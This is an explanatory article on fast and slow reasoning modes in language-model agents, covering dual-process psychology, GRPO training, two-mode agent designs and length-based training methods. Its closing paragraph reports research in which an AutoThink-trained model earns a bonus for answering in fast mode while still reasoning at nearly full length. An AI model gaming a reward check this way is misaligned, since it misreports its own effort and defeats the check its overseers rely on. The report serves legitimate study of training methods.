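# Fast and deliberate response modes in language-model agents: System 1 and System 2 architectures

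## What do System 1 and System 2 mean, in people and in language models?

A language model can answer a question directly, or it can write out a long stretch of reasoning before answering. Engineers often call the direct way "System 1" and the reasoned way "System 2", terms borrowed from the psychology of human thought. Products tend to label them "instant" and "thinking"; plainer names are fast mode and slow mode. Many current systems offer both because the slow mode tends to do better on hard questions but takes more time and computing on every question. The choice matters most in agents, programs in which a model carries out a long task in many steps, because it comes up at each step.

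The psychological terms came with a theory attached, and with a long quarrel about that theory. Some of the quarrel bears directly on software.

### Two kinds of thinking in people

According to dual-process theories, human thinking comes in two kinds, one quick and intuitive, the other slow and reflective. The idea is very old, but its modern form in the study of reasoning dates from the 1970s, when the psychologists Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans worked with a puzzle about four cards. Each card has a letter on one side and a digit on the other, and the visible sides show A, D, 3 and 7. The task is to decide which cards must be turned over to find out whether this rule is true: if a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other.

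The answer is A and 7. The rule would be broken if the A had anything other than a 3 behind it, or if the 7 had an A behind it. Nothing behind the 3 could break it. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) reports that only around 10% of people get this right. Most choose the A alone, or the A and the 3, the cards the rule mentions. When asked why, they defend the choice in terms of logic. Wason and Evans concluded that one process had picked the cards and a different one had supplied the reasons.

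By the late 1990s about a dozen theories of this sort existed, each with its own pair of names. Keith Stanovich put them side by side in 1999 under the neutral labels System 1 and System 2, and he and Richard West made the labels standard in a 2000 paper. Most people know the labels from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). Kahneman's examples of System 1 include answering 2 + 2, reading words on a billboard, driving on an empty road and, for a chess master, finding a strong move. Multiplying 17 by 24 takes System 2. The chess example shows that fast thinking need not be crude, because years of practice can turn slow work into quick recognition.

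In the best-known demonstration, people have to work out the price of a ball. Together with a bat it comes to $1.10, and the bat is a dollar more expensive. Ten cents comes to mind at once, but it is wrong, because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs *x* dollars, then *x* + (*x* + 1.00) = 1.10, so the ball costs five cents. *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) combined this problem with two similar ones into the Cognitive Reflection Test and reported the scores of 3,428 people, most of them American students, across 35 studies. A third got none right, and 17% got all three. Even at MIT, fewer than half had a perfect score.

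Part of Frederick's evidence that the wrong answer comes first is that people often crossed out "10 cents" next to "5 cents" in the margins of their test papers, and never the reverse. When he asked people how many others would solve the problem, those who had answered 10 cents guessed 92% and those who had answered 5 cents guessed 62%, so the people who got it wrong found it easier. A feeling of ease is therefore a poor guide to whether a problem needs more thought. Evans and Stanovich also cite experiments in which people who felt confident in a first answer spent less time rethinking it, even on tasks where confidence had no relation to accuracy.

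Theorists disagree about how the two kinds of thinking interact. Steven Sloman argued that they run in parallel and sometimes conflict. Evans, Stanovich and Kahneman hold that intuition supplies a default answer, which reflection may then change. The second view closely resembles escalation in software, where a system starts in fast mode and switches to slow mode when there are signs of a problem.

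### Are there really two systems?

Textbook accounts give each system a set of features. System 1 is fast, effortless, unconscious and automatic, and System 2 is slow, effortful, conscious and controlled. Keren and Schul criticized this grouping in *Two Is Not Always Better Than One* (2009). Speed, effort and awareness do not always vary together. Someone checking a bill under time pressure is deliberate and fast. A name that comes to mind an hour after someone has stopped trying to remember it arrives slowly and without effort. If the features can vary separately, listing them does not establish that there are two systems. There might be one process that varies by degree, or many processes.

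Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer pointed out that six either/or features distinguishing the two systems allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations, but only two would occur if the features always went together. They proposed that intuitive and deliberate judgments both come from applying rules.

Evans and Stanovich conceded a good deal of this. They had already stopped using the labels System 1 and System 2, because "System 1" sounds like one thing and in fact covers many, among them emotional reactions, innate abilities and well-drilled habits. They write of Type 1 and Type 2 processes instead, and they cut the definition down to a few features:

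- Type 1 processes are autonomous. They run when something triggers them, and they make little demand on working memory, the small store in which people hold and manipulate information.
- Type 2 processes need working memory, and they involve "cognitive decoupling", the ability to keep a supposition apart from what one believes. Trying out "suppose the ball costs ten cents" and following where it leads is an example.

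On this definition, the other properties on the textbook list, including speed, usually but not always accompany the defining property. The 64 combinations are no longer a problem, because the theory needs only one property that always separates the two types.

Evans and Stanovich's best evidence comes from experiments that interfere with deliberation. In a 1983 study, people judged whether conclusions followed from their premises. 71% accepted an invalid argument whose conclusion sounded true (some addictive things are not cigarettes), while only 56% accepted a valid argument whose conclusion sounded false (some vitamin tablets are not nutritional). When later experimenters imposed a time limit or gave people something else to keep in mind, believability swayed them more and their logic got worse. Their errors shifted toward the believable answer, whereas we would expect more random guessing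 if the extra load had only made the task harder. This is good evidence that something different happens when reflection is blocked, but weaker evidence that the boundary lies exactly where Evans and Stanovich draw it.

*The dual-process turn* (2016) argues that the narrower definition fails too. De Neys, in *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking*, disputes the assumption that some answers can come only from deliberation. Later work on the Cognitive Reflection Test gives him some support, since many people who solve the items seem to start with the right answer, and skill with numbers explains part of the scores. *The dual-system approach is a useful heuristic*, a reply to De Neys, goes further and treats how far each process has System 1 or System 2 features as a question to settle by experiment.

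The most important part of Evans and Stanovich's reply for software is the distinction between types of thinking and modes. Modes are styles of Type 2 thinking that vary along a scale, so a person can work through a rule slowly and carefully, quickly and casually, or anywhere in between. Evans and Stanovich think some of their critics had found a scale of effort and mistaken it for proof that there are no types.

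### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network that reads text and computes, for each token it knows, the probability that this token comes next. A token is a short word or a piece of one. The system picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, and so on until the answer ends. For a question *x* and an answer made of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₜ, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

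p(*y* | *x*) = p(*y*₁ | *x*) × p(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × p(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

Each factor takes one run of the network, so a five-hundred-token answer takes five hundred runs. Computation and delay therefore grow with response length, which is why researchers commonly use length to tell the two modes apart.

A chain of thought is reasoning text that the model writes before its answer. It helps for a fairly simple reason. The network does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so a model that must answer the bat-and-ball question in its first token has to get from the prices to "5" within a single run. A model that first writes 2*x* + 1.00 = 1.10 can read that line back on the next run and has only a small step left. The text works as scratch paper. (The puzzle is by now so famous that a current model has probably met the answer in its training text and would get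 it right in either mode. Fresh problems show the difference better.)

Early on, users got chains of thought by asking for them in the prompt. Reasoning models write long ones because their developers trained them to. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, gives OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as examples and describes them as trading speed for reasoning quality. A hybrid reasoning model combines the fast and deliberate modes. Some hybrids have an on/off switch, and others have effort levels such as low, medium and high.

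An agent runs a language model in a loop. On each turn, the model reads its input, may write some reasoning, and then acts, for instance by searching the web, editing a file or running a program. The result is added to its input for the next turn. An agent that takes 40 turns to fix a software bug and writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning on each turn writes 40,000 in total. If only five of the turns were difficult, 5,000 tokens might have been enough, provided there was a way to identify those five.

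### How GRPO trains a model

Much of the training behind these models is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things, receives scores and shifts toward whatever scored well. A widely used method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It works like this:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one question, perhaps eight or sixteen. The system picks tokens partly at random, so the answers differ.
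2. A scoring rule marks each answer. For a mathematics problem it might give 1 for a correct final result and 0 for anything else.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the spread of the scores (their standard deviation). The result is the answer's advantage.
4. The program adjusts the network so that the tokens in above-average answers become more likely and those in below-average answers less likely. It limits the size of each adjustment to keep the training stable, then moves on to the next question.

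If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all four had been correct, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that question.

If training scores answers only on correctness, a correct answer of 50 tokens gets the same score as one of 5,000, so training does not directly favor the shorter one. Developers who want brief answers to easy questions have to include length, or the choice of mode, in the score.

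### What carries over and what does not

The trade-off between effort and accuracy carries over well from people to language models. Someone who stops to check the price of the ball takes a few more seconds and is more likely to be right, and a model that writes out the equation uses more tokens to similar effect. Evans and Stanovich call it a fallacy to blame every error on intuition and credit every correct answer to reflection, and their warning also applies to models. Fast responses work well in situations that practice has covered, and slow reasoning can go wrong.

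The separate machinery behind the two types of human thinking mostly does not carry over to language models. Evans and Stanovich base their case for two types on working memory, different patterns of brain activity and differing links with intelligence. Some software pairs a small fast model with a large slow one, but in most two-mode systems one network does both kinds of work, and the slow mode runs the same token-by-token process for longer. In Evans and Stanovich's vocabulary, this looks more like a difference of mode than of type, and effort levels look even more so. A defender of the analogy could fairly answer that the written reasoning serves as a working memory, and that a model can write down a supposition, follow it and drop it. But a direct answer of more than one token also builds on the text before it, so the difference is still one of degree.

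Effort also means something different for people and for models. People avoid hard thinking partly because it is unpleasant. When a model reasons for longer, the burden falls on whoever pays for the computing and whoever waits for the answer, not on the model.

The labels are also loose enough that writers on AI apply them in opposite ways. Roitman calls all ordinary language models "System 2 machines" because they generate text one token at a time, so even a chatbot's fast mode is System 2. He keeps "System 1" for specialized models that return a decision in one or a few runs, such as the probability that an email is spam. By Roitman's figures, which vary with model size and hardware, these specialized models take 10 to 70 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes half a second to five seconds. Roitman offers the terms as an analogy about computation and does not claim that the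 networks think as people do.

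## How are a fast and a slow mode built into one agent?

Builders can put an agent's fast and slow modes in two separate models, as in several agents that drew attention in 2023 and 2024, or in a single model, as in most systems today.

### A small model that acts and a large one that plans

*SWIFTSAGE* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2023) is a two-model agent built for ScienceWorld, a text-only simulation of science experiments. ScienceWorld has ten locations, more than 200 types of object and 30 types of task, such as boiling a substance or testing whether an unknown material conducts electricity. The agent types an action, reads the result, and earns up to 100 points as it completes the stages of a task.

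The fast half, Swift, is a very small language model, with 770 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Lin and colleagues trained it to imitate a hand-written program that solves each task in the fewest actions. From transcripts of that program, Swift learned to predict the next action from the last ten actions and their results. The slow half, Sage, is OpenAI's GPT-4 with two prompts. The first prompt asks which objects the task needs, which are still missing, what the subgoals are, which subgoal comes next, and whether the agent has made any mistakes. These questions had to draw out the reasoning because GPT-4 had no built-in reasoning mode. The second prompt asks GPT-4 to turn the next subgoal into a list of actions, usually about five.

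Suppose the task is to boil something and the stove turns out to be broken. Swift goes first, because it is good at opening moves: it finds the kitchen, fetches a pot and tries to turn on the stove. Left alone, it tends to repeat useless actions at this point, since its training transcripts contained only correct moves and never showed a recovery. To prevent this, the agent hands control to Sage whenever one of these conditions holds:

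- Five actions in a row have earned no points.
- Swift proposes an action that the simulator does not allow.
- Swift is about to do something critical, such as give the final answer.
- The result of an action suggests that something has gone wrong, as with the stove.

Sage plans a way around the problem, such as finding another source of heat, and puts its actions in a queue. The agent works through the queue without calling GPT-4 again, and then Swift takes over.

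SwiftSage scored 84.7 on average, compared with 49.2 for Swift alone and 36.4 for ReAct, a standard method in which GPT-4 reasons and picks one action at a time. The gap between SwiftSage and ReAct was widest on long tasks, where they scored 83.0 and 21.1. SwiftSage also used fewer GPT-4 tokens per action, 757 against ReAct's 1,971.

The comparison favors SwiftSage somewhat. Swift had learned from expert transcripts of the same 30 types of task, whereas the GPT-4 agents saw one or two worked examples, and Swift alone beat ReAct. The rise from 49 for Swift alone to 85 for SwiftSage is better evidence for combining the two modes. The handover rule also relies on points the simulator awards along the way to detect when the agent is stuck, and few real jobs provide them. Lin and colleagues wrote the rule by hand and suggested learning it as a next step.

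### One part talks while another plans

Swift and Sage take turns, but the two halves of the agent in *Agents Thinking Fast and Slow* (Christakopoulou, Mourad and Matarić, 2024) work at the same time. The Talker converses with the user while the Reasoner works in the background, searching for information, making plans and keeping structured notes about the user. The Reasoner saves its notes to a shared memory, and the Talker reads the latest version before each reply. Both ran on the same model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, with different prompts for their different jobs.

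Christakopoulou and colleagues tried the design on a sleep coach that moves through three phases: understanding the user, setting goals and planning. The Reasoner records the current phase in its notes. If that phase is planning, the Talker waits for the Reasoner to finish. Otherwise, it replies at once.

In one sample conversation, the user asks for help planning a relaxing bedtime environment. The notes read "understanding", so the Talker immediately asks what might be disturbing the user's sleep. The user mentions noise and light and asks for a plan. The Reasoner should handle that request, but the notes have not changed yet, so the Talker writes its own plan without waiting. The plan begins with a list of noise sources and goes on to earplugs and curtains. The advice is sensible but generic, and it links to no resources. Christakopoulou and colleagues call this kind of failure a "snap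 judgement".

The user then asks for smaller steps and some resources. The notes now read "planning", so the Talker waits for the Reasoner. The Reasoner returns videos and a step to work on, which the Talker copies into its reply. The Reasoner calls this step, choosing a calming color palette, the first step of "your plan", but the plan the user had just read started with noise.

The waiting rule can fail when the Reasoner falls behind, because the Talker decides whether to wait by reading the phase, which the Reasoner writes. Christakopoulou and colleagues suggest that the Talker should eventually determine on its own whether a message needs the Reasoner. Their evidence consists of sample conversations, with no measurements of the delay saved or the quality of the advice.

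### One model with a switch

A halfway design keeps one base model and adds small modules, called adapters, for separate jobs. *Visual Agents as Fast and Slow Thinkers* (Sun, Jin and colleagues, 2024) applies this design to questions about images. One adapter determines whether the model can answer directly. It triggers slow mode if the relevant object is too small to make out, or if the question describes the object indirectly, as in "the appliance for storing and cooling food" for a refrigerator. It then identifies what is missing and where to look, and other adapters mark out that region before the model answers.

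Dualformer needs no separate part to choose between the fast and slow modes. *Dualformer* (Su, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) trained small models, most of them to find the shortest route through a maze. Each training example contained a maze, a record of a search by the standard route-finding algorithm A*, and the route. A* keeps a list of squares it could explore and repeatedly explores the one with the lowest cost, which is the distance covered so far plus an estimate of the distance left. A "create" entry in the record adds a square to the list, and a "close" entry marks a square as finished.

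During training, Su and colleagues deleted parts of these records at random, at four levels:

1. Delete all the "close" entries.
2. Delete the costs as well.
3. Delete a random 30% of the "create" entries as well.
4. Delete the whole record, leaving only the maze and the route.

For the maze models, 45% of training examples kept the full search record and 5% kept only the answer. The other half was split equally among the first three levels, which shortened the record.

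To run the trained model in fast mode, the user puts the token "plan" after the maze, and the model writes the route immediately. With "create" in the same position, the model writes search steps first, since "create" is how a search record starts. A token with this job is a control prefix. If the user leaves it out, the model chooses its own first token and therefore its own mode. On 1,000 new mazes of 30 by 30 squares, the results were as follows:

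| Model | Found a shortest route at least once in 64 tries | At least three times in 64 | Average reasoning, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dualformer, fast | 80.0% | 66.0% | none |
| Same network, trained on answers only | 30.0% | 26.0% | none |
| Dualformer, slow | 97.6% | 93.2% | 854 |
| Same network, trained on full records | 93.3% | 82.4% | 1,538 |
| Dualformer, automatic | 96.6% | 92.1% | 617 |

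Counting a maze as solved if at least one of 64 tries succeeds is generous, and the fast mode's score drops most when three must succeed. Still, the fast mode did far better than a network trained only on answers, so training on written-out searches improved answers that contain no search. The abbreviated records also helped, since models that Su and colleagues trained on only full records and bare answers did worse in both modes.

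In automatic mode, the share of successful routes that came from slow mode rose with the size of the maze and the number of walls. This suggests good judgment about difficulty, though Su and colleagues acknowledge that part of the rise may come from fast attempts failing more often on hard mazes, since the count covers only successful routes.

Even in slow mode, a version trained on mazes with 30% to 50% walls solved none of the test mazes with 10% or 20% walls. Su and colleagues also applied the idea to two general language models by deleting random steps from worked solutions to mathematics problems. The gains were small. Mistral-7B's accuracy on one attempt rose from 16.9% to at most 18.6% in slow mode, and from 9.6% to at most 11.8% in fast mode.

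### Switches, effort levels and budgets

According to *HRBench* (2026), current hybrid models let users control reasoning in three ways. The most common is a switch between "think" and "no-think". Some models instead have effort levels, such as the low, medium and high settings of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B. The third is a numeric budget that caps the number of reasoning tokens. The software running the model can enforce the cap by inserting the end-of-reasoning marker at the limit, so the model has to answer with whatever it has worked out so far.

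Experiments in *Mid-Think* (2026) indicate that a small set of trigger tokens largely determines whether a hybrid model thinks, much as "plan" and "create" do in Dualformer. Rearranging the trigger tokens in *Mid-Think* produced a medium amount of reasoning without further training, but the method could not produce an arbitrary amount, such as 10% or 70% of the usual length.

Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models have a switch that turns thinking on or off. Thinking is on by default in a version with 35 billion parameters, according to LM Studio's *qwen3.5 35b a3b*, and off by default in the 2-billion version, according to FriendliAI's *Qwen3.5 Highlights*.

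Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, has replaced its switch between fast and slow modes with levels of thinking effort. Its Kimi K2.5 supported both instant and thinking modes, according to NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.5*. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, always thinks. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model's public description, lists the levels low, high and max, with max as the default. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, has the same levels, and in *use thinking effort* Moonshot AI tells developers to remove the old thinking setting. One of the strongest open models therefore has no fast mode in the strict sense, only a shorter slow one. Companies also use the same level names differently, with "high" as the top setting in gpt-oss and the middle one in K3.

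K3 also relies on the application to send its earlier reasoning back along with the conversation. In Moonshot AI's example, a user asks for three random numbers, and the model lists five in its reasoning but gives only the first three as its answer. When the user asks for the other two, the model can supply them only if it has received that reasoning. In an agent that runs for many turns, the returned reasoning keeps adding to the text the model must read.

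The user or the developer picks the setting for all these controls. Some products instead choose automatically, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 with its router and Anthropic's Claude with adaptive thinking.

### Turning slow work into a fast habit

Training can try to turn a language model's slow work into quick answers, as practice does for a chess master. Ordinary reinforcement learning does this clumsily. In GRPO, every token of a response gets the same advantage, so if a model wanders down three dead ends and then finds the right answer, training makes the dead ends more likely too. Chung, Du and Fu (2025), in *Thinker*, split each question into four stages and scored every stage separately:

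1. **Fast answer.** The model answers in at most 1,000 tokens and scores 1 if it is right.
2. **Check.** With up to 6,000 tokens, the model decides whether its answer was correct, and scores points for a correct verdict.
3. **Slow answer.** If the fast answer was wrong, the model tries again with up to 6,000 tokens, and scores 1 if it is now right.
4. **Summary.** After a correct slow answer, the model sees the question again and writes a short solution, in at most 1,000 tokens, that reaches the same result.

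The scoring of the check stage keeps the model from always giving the same verdict. If a fraction *p* of recent fast answers were right, a correct "yes" earns 1 − *p* and a correct "no" earns *p*. When *p* is 0.25, a model that always answers "no" is right three times in four and earns 0.25 each time, an average of about 0.19. A model that always answers "yes" is right one time in four and earns 0.75, which gives the same average. A perfect checker averages 0.375. A model can score above 0.19 only by telling right answers from wrong ones.

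The summary stage is meant to turn slow work into a habit. Its score is

*R* = [1 if the summary's answer matches the slow answer, otherwise 0] + *c* × log P(summary | fast-stage prompt)

where P is the probability that the model would have written this summary in the fast stage and *c* is 0.001. The logarithm is negative, and it is very negative for text that the fast stage would hardly ever produce. If it comes to −200, the summary loses 0.2 points. A bare answer with no steps tends to lose heavily, because the fast stage would rarely get the right answer that way. Summaries of fewer than 300 tokens score zero. The model is thus rewarded for a brief solution in a style that its fast stage could plausibly use.

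The model writes a summary only during training. In use, it gives a fast answer, checks it, and goes on to the slow stage only if the answer fails that check. A user in a hurry can stop the model after the fast answer.

Chung and colleagues tested two models with 1.5 billion parameters on eight sets of questions, mostly mathematics. Their method raised average accuracy from 24.9% with ordinary training to 27.9% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and from 45.9% to 49.8% for a version that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1. The fast stage alone reached 26.8% with the first model, more than ordinary training with a limit of 8,000 tokens, but only 37.6% with the second. A model that already reasons well can therefore lose more accuracy under a tight token limit.

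When Chung and colleagues left out the summary stage with the first model, fast accuracy fell to 24.8%, while final accuracy stayed the same. The summaries therefore seem to improve fast answers, though the effect is about two points on one small model. The full procedure also produced longer responses than ordinary training did, because the model kept rechecking the same answer. A "fast" answer of up to 1,000 tokens with worked steps is closer to a low effort level than to a direct answer.

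### How the designs compare

The Talker-Reasoner design deals with delay most directly, because the user gets a reply while the planning continues. SwiftSage stops to plan, but each stop yields several actions. With a single model, the user usually waits for all of the reasoning. According to Agno's *Moonshot Reasoning Effort*, K3 at its max reasoning level can think for a minute or more about a prompt that does not need it, and the low level is several times faster. Customers can also shorten the wait without choosing a lower reasoning level, because Moonshot sells a version of K3.1 Pro that runs two to three times faster at twice the price (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

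Using a separate small model saves more money per decision than turning off thinking in a large model, which produces fewer tokens but still runs the large network for each one. Roitman estimates that a general language model can cost 40 to 400 times as much per decision as a specialized small one. Reducing reasoning still saves a lot. At K3.1 Pro's standard price of $10 per million output tokens, the bug-fixing agent's 40,000 tokens of reasoning, described earlier, would cost 40 cents, while 5,000 would cost 5 cents. Small models must also be trained, however. Swift needed expert transcripts, which ScienceWorld's hand-written solver could supply for free, but most workplaces have no such solver.

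Using one model for both modes makes them more likely to agree, since they draw on the same knowledge and usually the same conversation. Otherwise they can conflict, as in the sleep coach, whose two parts gave the user different plans. Modes that share a network can still disagree. Dualformer uses the same network for both, but on large mazes its fast mode missed shortest routes that its slow mode found.

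Separate models for the two modes are easier to upgrade than a single shared one. Lin and colleagues point out that another large model can replace GPT-4 in SwiftSage without changes to the rest of the agent. When both modes share one set of weights, training that improves one may alter the other; *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) proposes separate weights for each mode inside one model. Chung and colleagues tested how much the later stages of an agent depend on its fast answers. They kept the fully trained reasoning model for the later stages but let earlier versions of it write the fast answers. The later stages could make up for a mediocre first attempt but not for a very poor one. Final accuracy fell only from 49.8% to 49.2% when a partly trained version wrote the fast answers and got 28.9% of them right, but it fell to 36.3% when the untrained version wrote them.

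SwiftSage, Talker-Reasoner and Dualformer are dated, but several of their ideas are still in use in 2026. Roitman describes small, fast models inside agent loops that choose a tool or check whether a reply is safe to show, and pass uncertain cases to a slower model. SwiftSage's handover at the first sign of trouble is now done as escalation within one model, which *HRBench* lists among the main ways to switch modes. Dualformer's control token resembles today's think and no-think switches. Sage's five planning questions are the least relevant today, since reasoning models now make plans without that kind of prompting.

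## How is response length used to define and check the mode?

To train or test a system with two modes, developers need a way to tell fast responses from slow ones. Most count tokens, which is easy to do. They use the count to sort training questions into fast and slow ones, to set a target for training, and to check that a model set to answer directly does so.

### Sorting questions by length

Models that answer questions about images vary the length of their responses before anyone trains them to. Lin, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Think Fast and Slow for Visual Language Models*, compared four such models. All four wrote long responses to mathematics problems, medium ones to questions about charts or counting, and short ones when they only had to recognize something or read text in the picture. Lin, Chi and colleagues turned this habit into a two-mode model called DualMindVLM:

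1. The base model, Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters, answers each training question eight times.
2. If the eight responses average under 100 tokens, the question counts as fast. If they average over 200, it counts as slow. Questions in between get neither label.
3. Questions that the base model always gets right or always gets wrong drop out, because GRPO learns little from them.
4. Each label gets a control prefix, "Short Thinking:" or "Long Thinking:". The model's instructions ask for a concise thought after the first. After the second, they ask for an analysis of the question, a description of the image and a self-check.

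This produced 37,506 questions, split almost evenly between the labels. The labels depend only on how much the base model wrote, not on whether its longer responses were more accurate.

GRPO training then uses eight responses per question. Four must begin with the prefix that matches the label, and the model begins the other four as it likes. (Without the length labels, the model soon used only its fast mode.) Each response *y* earns

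*r*(*y*) = *r*ₐ(*y*) + *r*_f(*y*)

where *r*ₐ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *r*_f is 1 if the response begins with the prefix that matches the label and 0.5 if it begins with the other prefix.

Suppose a question has the slow label. Three of the four forced responses are right and score 2 each, while the fourth is wrong and scores 1. Two of the four free responses begin with "Long Thinking:", one right (2) and one wrong (1). The other two begin with "Short Thinking:", one right (1.5) and one wrong (0.5). The average score is 1.5. In DualMindVLM's version of GRPO, the advantage is the score minus the average, so correct slow responses get +0.5 and the wrong fast one gets −1. The correct fast response gets 0, so training doesn't reinforce it, even though it reached the answer with less text.

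DualMindVLM gives short answers in its fast mode. When shown 4 dots in 2 equal groups and asked how many are in each, it answers in 20 tokens, while the same base model trained with ordinary GRPO uses 123.

To test how much the cutoffs matter, Lin, Chi and colleagues trained separate models on 10,000 questions each, half labeled fast and half labeled slow, and averaged their results over six tests. They assigned one model's labels at random.

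| Cutoffs, in tokens | Accuracy | Fast responses | Slow responses | All responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random labels) | 68.9% | 72 tokens | 131 tokens | 98 tokens |
| Under 100, over 200 | 70.1% | 23 | 275 | 164 |
| Under 50, over 200 | 69.8% | 23 | 302 | 197 |
| Under 100, over 250 | 69.8% | 29 | 290 | 173 |

Length labels made slow responses about ten times as long as fast ones, compared with less than twice as long under random labels. The difference under random labels probably comes from the instructions, which describe the two modes differently.

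It is less clear that the separation caused the 1.2-point gain in accuracy. The models with length labels wrote at least two-thirds more text overall, which might be enough to explain the gain. The cutoffs also change the training set by selecting questions that the base model answers with clearly short or clearly long responses. Lin, Chi and colleagues acknowledge that this selection may account for some of DualMindVLM's improvement. The exact cutoff seems to matter little, though the test covered only a narrow range.

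### Giving training a length to aim at

DualMindVLM's formula contains no length, which affects training only through the label. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Dual Process Thinking for Efficient Large Language Model Reasoning*, put length into the score itself. Their method is called ACPO, for Adaptive Cognition Policy Optimization. It gives each question its own length budget, using the responses that GRPO samples anyway:

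*L*_budget = *p* × *L*_correct + (1 − *p*) × *L*_max

Here *p* is the share of responses that are correct, *L*_correct is the average length of the correct ones, and *L*_max is the length of the longest response, right or wrong. If the model solves a question seven times in eight, with correct responses averaging 600 tokens and a longest response of 2,000, the budget is 0.875 × 600 + 0.125 × 2,000 = 775 tokens. If it solves a harder question once in eight, with a correct response of 3,000 tokens and a longest response of 8,000, the budget is 7,375 tokens. The budget thus measures how hard a question is for this model at this point in its training.

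A response of length *L* then gets a length score based on how far it strays from the budget:

λ = (*L* − *L*_budget) / *L*_budget

The length score is tanh(−λ) for a correct response and tanh(λ) for a wrong one, where tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Under the 775-token budget, a correct response of 400 tokens scores about +0.45 and a correct one of 2,000 tokens scores about −0.92. The signs flip for wrong responses, so a short wrong response scores lower than a long one.

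The length score has a weight of 0.3 in the total, and correctness, scored as +1 or −1, has a weight of 0.6. The remaining 0.1 depends on the mixture of fast and slow reasoning, because an ACPO model can switch between the two within one response, marking each stretch with a tag. If more than half of the sampled responses were correct, a larger share of fast text scores higher. Otherwise, a larger share of slow text does. With these weights, a correct response always scores above 0.3 and a wrong one below −0.2, so a wrong response cannot outscore a correct one by being shorter.

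The tags also come from comparing solution lengths. Cheng and colleagues had a model solve each of several hundred problems at different lengths and kept the shortest and longest correct solutions. GPT-4 then compared the two, tagging steps that appeared in both as slow, because they counted as essential, and steps that the short solution skipped or only summarized as fast. The starting model learned the tags from 745 such examples.

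On the 2024 problems from AIME, a hard mathematics contest for American high-school students, ACPO cut the responses of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 16,894 tokens to 6,670, while accuracy rose from 28.9% to 30.0%. On MATH-500, a set of easier competition problems, ACPO cut length from 5,708 tokens to 1,679, but accuracy fell from 83.9% to 81.0%. GRPO that rewarded only correctness shortened the MATH-500 responses to 3,098 tokens, with 84.5% accuracy. With an 8-billion-parameter model, ACPO did not shorten MATH-500 responses any more than this version of GRPO did.

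Adjusting for difficulty does seem useful. Cheng and colleagues compared ACPO with L1, a method that trains a model to keep to a set length whatever the question. L1 cut the responses of another 1.5-billion-parameter model to about 2,000 tokens on AIME, and the model's accuracy fell from 43.1% to at most 23.3%. However, ACPO needs questions whose answers a program can check, since the budget depends on *p*. Also, when the model never solves a question, the budget equals its longest attempt, so long failures get a better length score than short ones, whether or not the extra text brought the model closer to the answer.

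Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ADaPT*, object to any length reward that applies to a whole response, because encouraging the fast mode then weakens the deliberate one. Suppose four sampled responses to a question are all correct. Two are short and get 1.5 points, 1 for correctness and 0.5 for brevity, while two are long and get 1. The average is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so the long responses get an advantage of −1. GRPO then makes every token in them less likely, including the sound reasoning of the kind the model will need on harder questions.

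ACPO reduces this problem but does not remove it. On the harder question above, a correct response of 3,000 tokens is far under its 7,375-token budget and receives a bonus. On the easier question, a correct response of 2,000 tokens still loses points on every token. DualMindVLM has a milder version of the problem. It gives a correct slow response to a fast question a reward of 1.5 and a correct fast response 2, and the difference applies to the whole text.

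Li and colleagues' remedy is to reward the choice of mode separately. An ADaPT model picks its mode with its first token, and the extra reward applies only to that token, when it selects slow mode:

*r*_mode = −[α(*A*_fast − γ) + (1 − α)(*A*_fast − *A*_slow)]

*A*_fast and *A*_slow are the accuracy of each mode in the sampled responses, γ is the accuracy that fast mode should reach, and α balances the two comparisons. With α and γ both at 0.5, the reward for choosing slow mode is −0.175 if fast mode is right 90% of the time and slow mode 95%, and +0.4 if fast mode is right 20% of the time and slow mode 70%. The reward for every later token depends only on whether the answer is correct. The formula contains no token count, so accuracy alone determines when a long response is worthwhile.

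Li and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model on seven sets of questions. Ordinary GRPO averaged 63.3% accuracy with 1,540 tokens per response. A method that penalized the length of the whole response averaged 61.0% with 1,299 tokens, and ADaPT averaged 62.7% with 1,031. When forced to use slow mode every time, the ADaPT model scored 63.7%, so training had preserved its long reasoning. That supports the argument, although on the two hardest sets ADaPT wrote less than the length-penalty method and was slightly less accurate.

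Li and colleagues' argument also depends on the simplification that a response's length is fixed once the model has picked its mode, but a slow response can run to 300 tokens or 3,000. ADaPT's forced slow mode averaged 1,569 tokens, no fewer than ordinary GRPO, because its reward doesn't discourage padding.

### Checking whether a short answer is short

A program can tell the modes apart by format. A reasoning model's response usually has a reasoning section, then a marker that closes it, then the answer. If the reasoning section is empty, the program counts the response as fast. This can be wrong, because a model can leave the section empty and do its reasoning in the answer.

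Training can encourage models to reason at length in fast mode. To favor fast mode, some methods give a correct answer a higher score when the reasoning section is empty. Gan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking*, examined a model from the first training stage of one such method, AutoThink. On AIME 2024, its supposedly fast responses averaged 10,845 tokens and its slow ones 11,976. The model earned the bonus for fast mode while reasoning at nearly full length.

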